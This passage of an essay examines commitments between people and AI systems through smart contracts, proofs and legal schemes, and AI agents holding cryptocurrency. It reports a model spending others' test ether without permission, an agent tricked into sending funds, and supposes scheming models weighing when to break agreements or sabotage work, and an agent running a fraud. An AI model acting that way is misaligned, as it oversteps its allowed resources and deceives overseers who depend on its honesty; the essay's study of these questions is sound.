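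Two successes in 2,849 are only limited reassurance for the company with 300 ether, because the 2025 models tested had one attempt per contract, and an agent under a spending limit could keep trying. Checking the contract with the same models before publishing it helps a great deal. But if nobody can change the contract afterwards, it also has to withstand every model released later. If each year's new models had a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that all the earlier ones missed, the chance of a break within ten years would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

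### What a proof leaves out

A mathematical proof would remove that risk for the property it covers. If someone proves that no sequence of transactions can make the contract release more than 1 ether a day, even a more intelligent agent can't find one. Tegmark and Omohundro go further, calling provable compliance the only path that guarantees control of highly capable AI.

The objection is that a proof holds only under its assumptions. The proof about the 300 ether assumes that Ethereum runs the code as written, that its operators don't fork the chain and that nobody can forge the owner's signature. AI-found results in cryptography could make that last assumption less certain. Proof checkers have had bugs too. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for them and found seven ways to make Rocq, an established checker, accept a proof of a false statement. The experiment led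 to fixes.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the agent may have other ways to spend. It could borrow, earn money at another address or persuade an employee to give it more. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) reports that a model with no funds for its task used somebody else's test currency, which has no real value, to pay for deploying a contract. A limit on spending the company's 300 ether would not have applied to that payment.

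Correct code can still lead to large losses, as the Terra blockchain's collapse in 2022 showed. Terra's dollar token relied on automatic exchanges with a second token to keep its value. Those exchanges worked as written, so proving the code correct would not have prevented the collapse. People lost confidence in both tokens, and about $45 billion in market value disappeared within a week.

### Promises made to an AI system

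People may also want an AI system to trust their promises. A developer might suspect that its model has aims of its own but isn't powerful enough to take over, and offer it a reward for a few years of safe and useful work. The model can't sue, because the law doesn't treat it as a person, so it has little reason to accept if the developer can later withhold the reward.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a way around this, based on a scheme by the law professor Gabriel Weil.

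1. The AI system names people it trusts. Nardo's sample list has 16 names, including Vitalik Buterin, and Nardo suggests the system would want people from several countries.
2. The company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. The person agrees to recommend publicly that the AI system work for the company. In return, the company agrees to pay that person if the system behaves as agreed and would spend the money acceptably.
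3. Each person promises the AI system to spend the payment as it asks. No court would enforce this promise.
4. The AI system does the work, from 2026 to 2028 in Nardo's example.
5. If the company refuses to pay, the people it signed with can sue, and they have promised to spend any settlement as the system asks.

The public recommendation gives each person an obligation under the contract, which the law requires for the contract to be valid. The AI system has to trust these people and the courts' willingness to protect them, but it doesn't have to trust the company.

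The promise's credibility matters because the AI system might gain more by breaking the agreement. Suppose the reward is worth 100 to it, and breaking the agreement would give it a 20 percent chance of something worth 200, or 40 on average. If it thinks it has a 30 percent chance of getting the reward, honest work is worth only 30, so it breaks the agreement. It works honestly only if it puts that chance above 40 percent. One commenter, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, replied that a sufficiently advanced AI system would always gain more by breaking the agreement. Nardo answered that the proposal is for near-future systems, not ones far beyond human control.

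The commenter eggsyntax suggested putting the reward in a smart contract, with the named people deciding whether to release it. That would stop those people from keeping the money, though the company would have to pay it in at the start.

| Arrangement | Who could cancel the promise later | What the AI system would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company's word | The company | Whether the company usually keeps its promises |
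| Nardo and Weil's scheme | The company, if it wins in court or can't pay, or a named person who keeps the money | That the contracts exist and the people are honest |
| A smart contract with named people as judges | Enough of those people, or the people who run the blockchain | The code, the deposit and the judges' honesty |
| A smart contract that pays on a fixed date | The people who run the blockchain | The code and the deposit |

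The last arrangement is the hardest to cancel, but it would pay even if the AI system had sabotaged its work. Code can't verify whether research was honest, so somebody has to judge that. Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, not from the legal or cryptographic mechanism.

### What an AI system can verify

A major advantage of a smart contract is that anyone can read it, but an AI system inside a company sees only what the company shows it. Mikhail Samin, another commenter, pointed out that the company could fake the whole arrangement. Nardo had no clever solution, but thought that unrestricted internet access would make a promise harder to fake, because a company can fake a video call from a trusted person far less easily than an email. David Manheim replied that such access also makes the system harder to monitor.

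Bitcoin's ledger would be fairly expensive to fake, because every block contains the solution to a mining puzzle. At $48,000 a coin, miners earn about $150,000 in new coins per block and probably spend a similar amount to find it. Six convincing fake blocks would cost the company around $900,000. That is more than it would save by faking a $100,000 reward, but faking a $10 million reward might be worthwhile. The AI system would also have to check the puzzle solutions itself, because the company could have altered any tool the system used.

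Collecting the money is similarly difficult, because a company that can record everything its model reads and writes could probably copy the model's private key. Unless the model runs where the company can't observe it, a person has to hold the money for it, so the arrangement again depends on trusting people.

For these reasons, some researchers focus on making companies more believable. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* says that for a deal to work, the AI system needs some basic trust that people aren't elaborately deceiving it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes a policy that would let models trust a company's honest offers. A company could abandon its policy, as Anthropic abandoned its pause, but a long record of honest dealing would still give a model some evidence that it can't get from code.

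Others doubt that people should make such deals at all. Replying to Nardo, Stephen Fowler warned that this line of research could make blackmail more credible and give a manipulative AI system more ways to influence society. Nardo agrees that AI systems shouldn't control large resources until humanity is much more secure, but is open to small, harmless payments sooner to show that people keep their word.

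### Agents with their own keys and money

Some agents already have wallets, with mixed results. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, mention one, Lobstar Wilde, that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 of ether. Some developers now run agents on networks of sealed hardware so that no single company controls the agents.

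Marino and Juels argue that such agents could do harm that is unusually hard to stop or undo. They imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it likes. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Investigators may be unable to trace the agent, and even if they shut it down, the contract can keep taking money from new victims. A contract that pays automatically would also help a harmful agent hire people, because they wouldn't need to trust the agent or even know that it was an AI system.

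They acknowledge that blockchains are less final than this suggests. Token issuers can freeze funds, some contracts have escape hatches, and Ethereum's community has intervened before. But Elem and Talmon's collection showed that people are much more likely to intervene when a lot of money is at stake, so Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 would be unlikely to persuade thousands of operators to install a fork. Irrevocability may therefore be strongest for mistakes and frauds that ruin a few people but don't threaten a whole blockchain.

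Suppose a foundation rewards an agent with a contract that pays for its servers until 2035 and that nobody can cancel. Three years later, the foundation discovers that the agent is running a fraud. It can report the agent to the server company and to exchanges, which still have some control over where the money goes, but that may not be enough if the agent runs on many independent computers and pays in tokens that nobody can freeze. The agent could rely on the promise because the foundation had given up the power to stop the payments, which it now needs.

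Marino and Juels call for research on spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts that agents publish. A daily limit could have made Lobstar Wilde's mistake much cheaper. The other measures let someone interfere with payments, so an agent would have to trust that person not to misuse that power.

A narrower power could preserve part of the promise. The foundation might let a named group pause the payments for 30 days at a time but never take the money. If the group can renew the pause forever, it can in effect cancel the promise, as with the exchange's payout. If it can't renew the pause, a harmful agent only has to wait. As long as people can't reliably tell what an AI system is aiming at, the renewable pause seems less risky, because the group can still release a payment it wrongly held back, but money that an agent has spent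 on a fraud usually can't be recovered.
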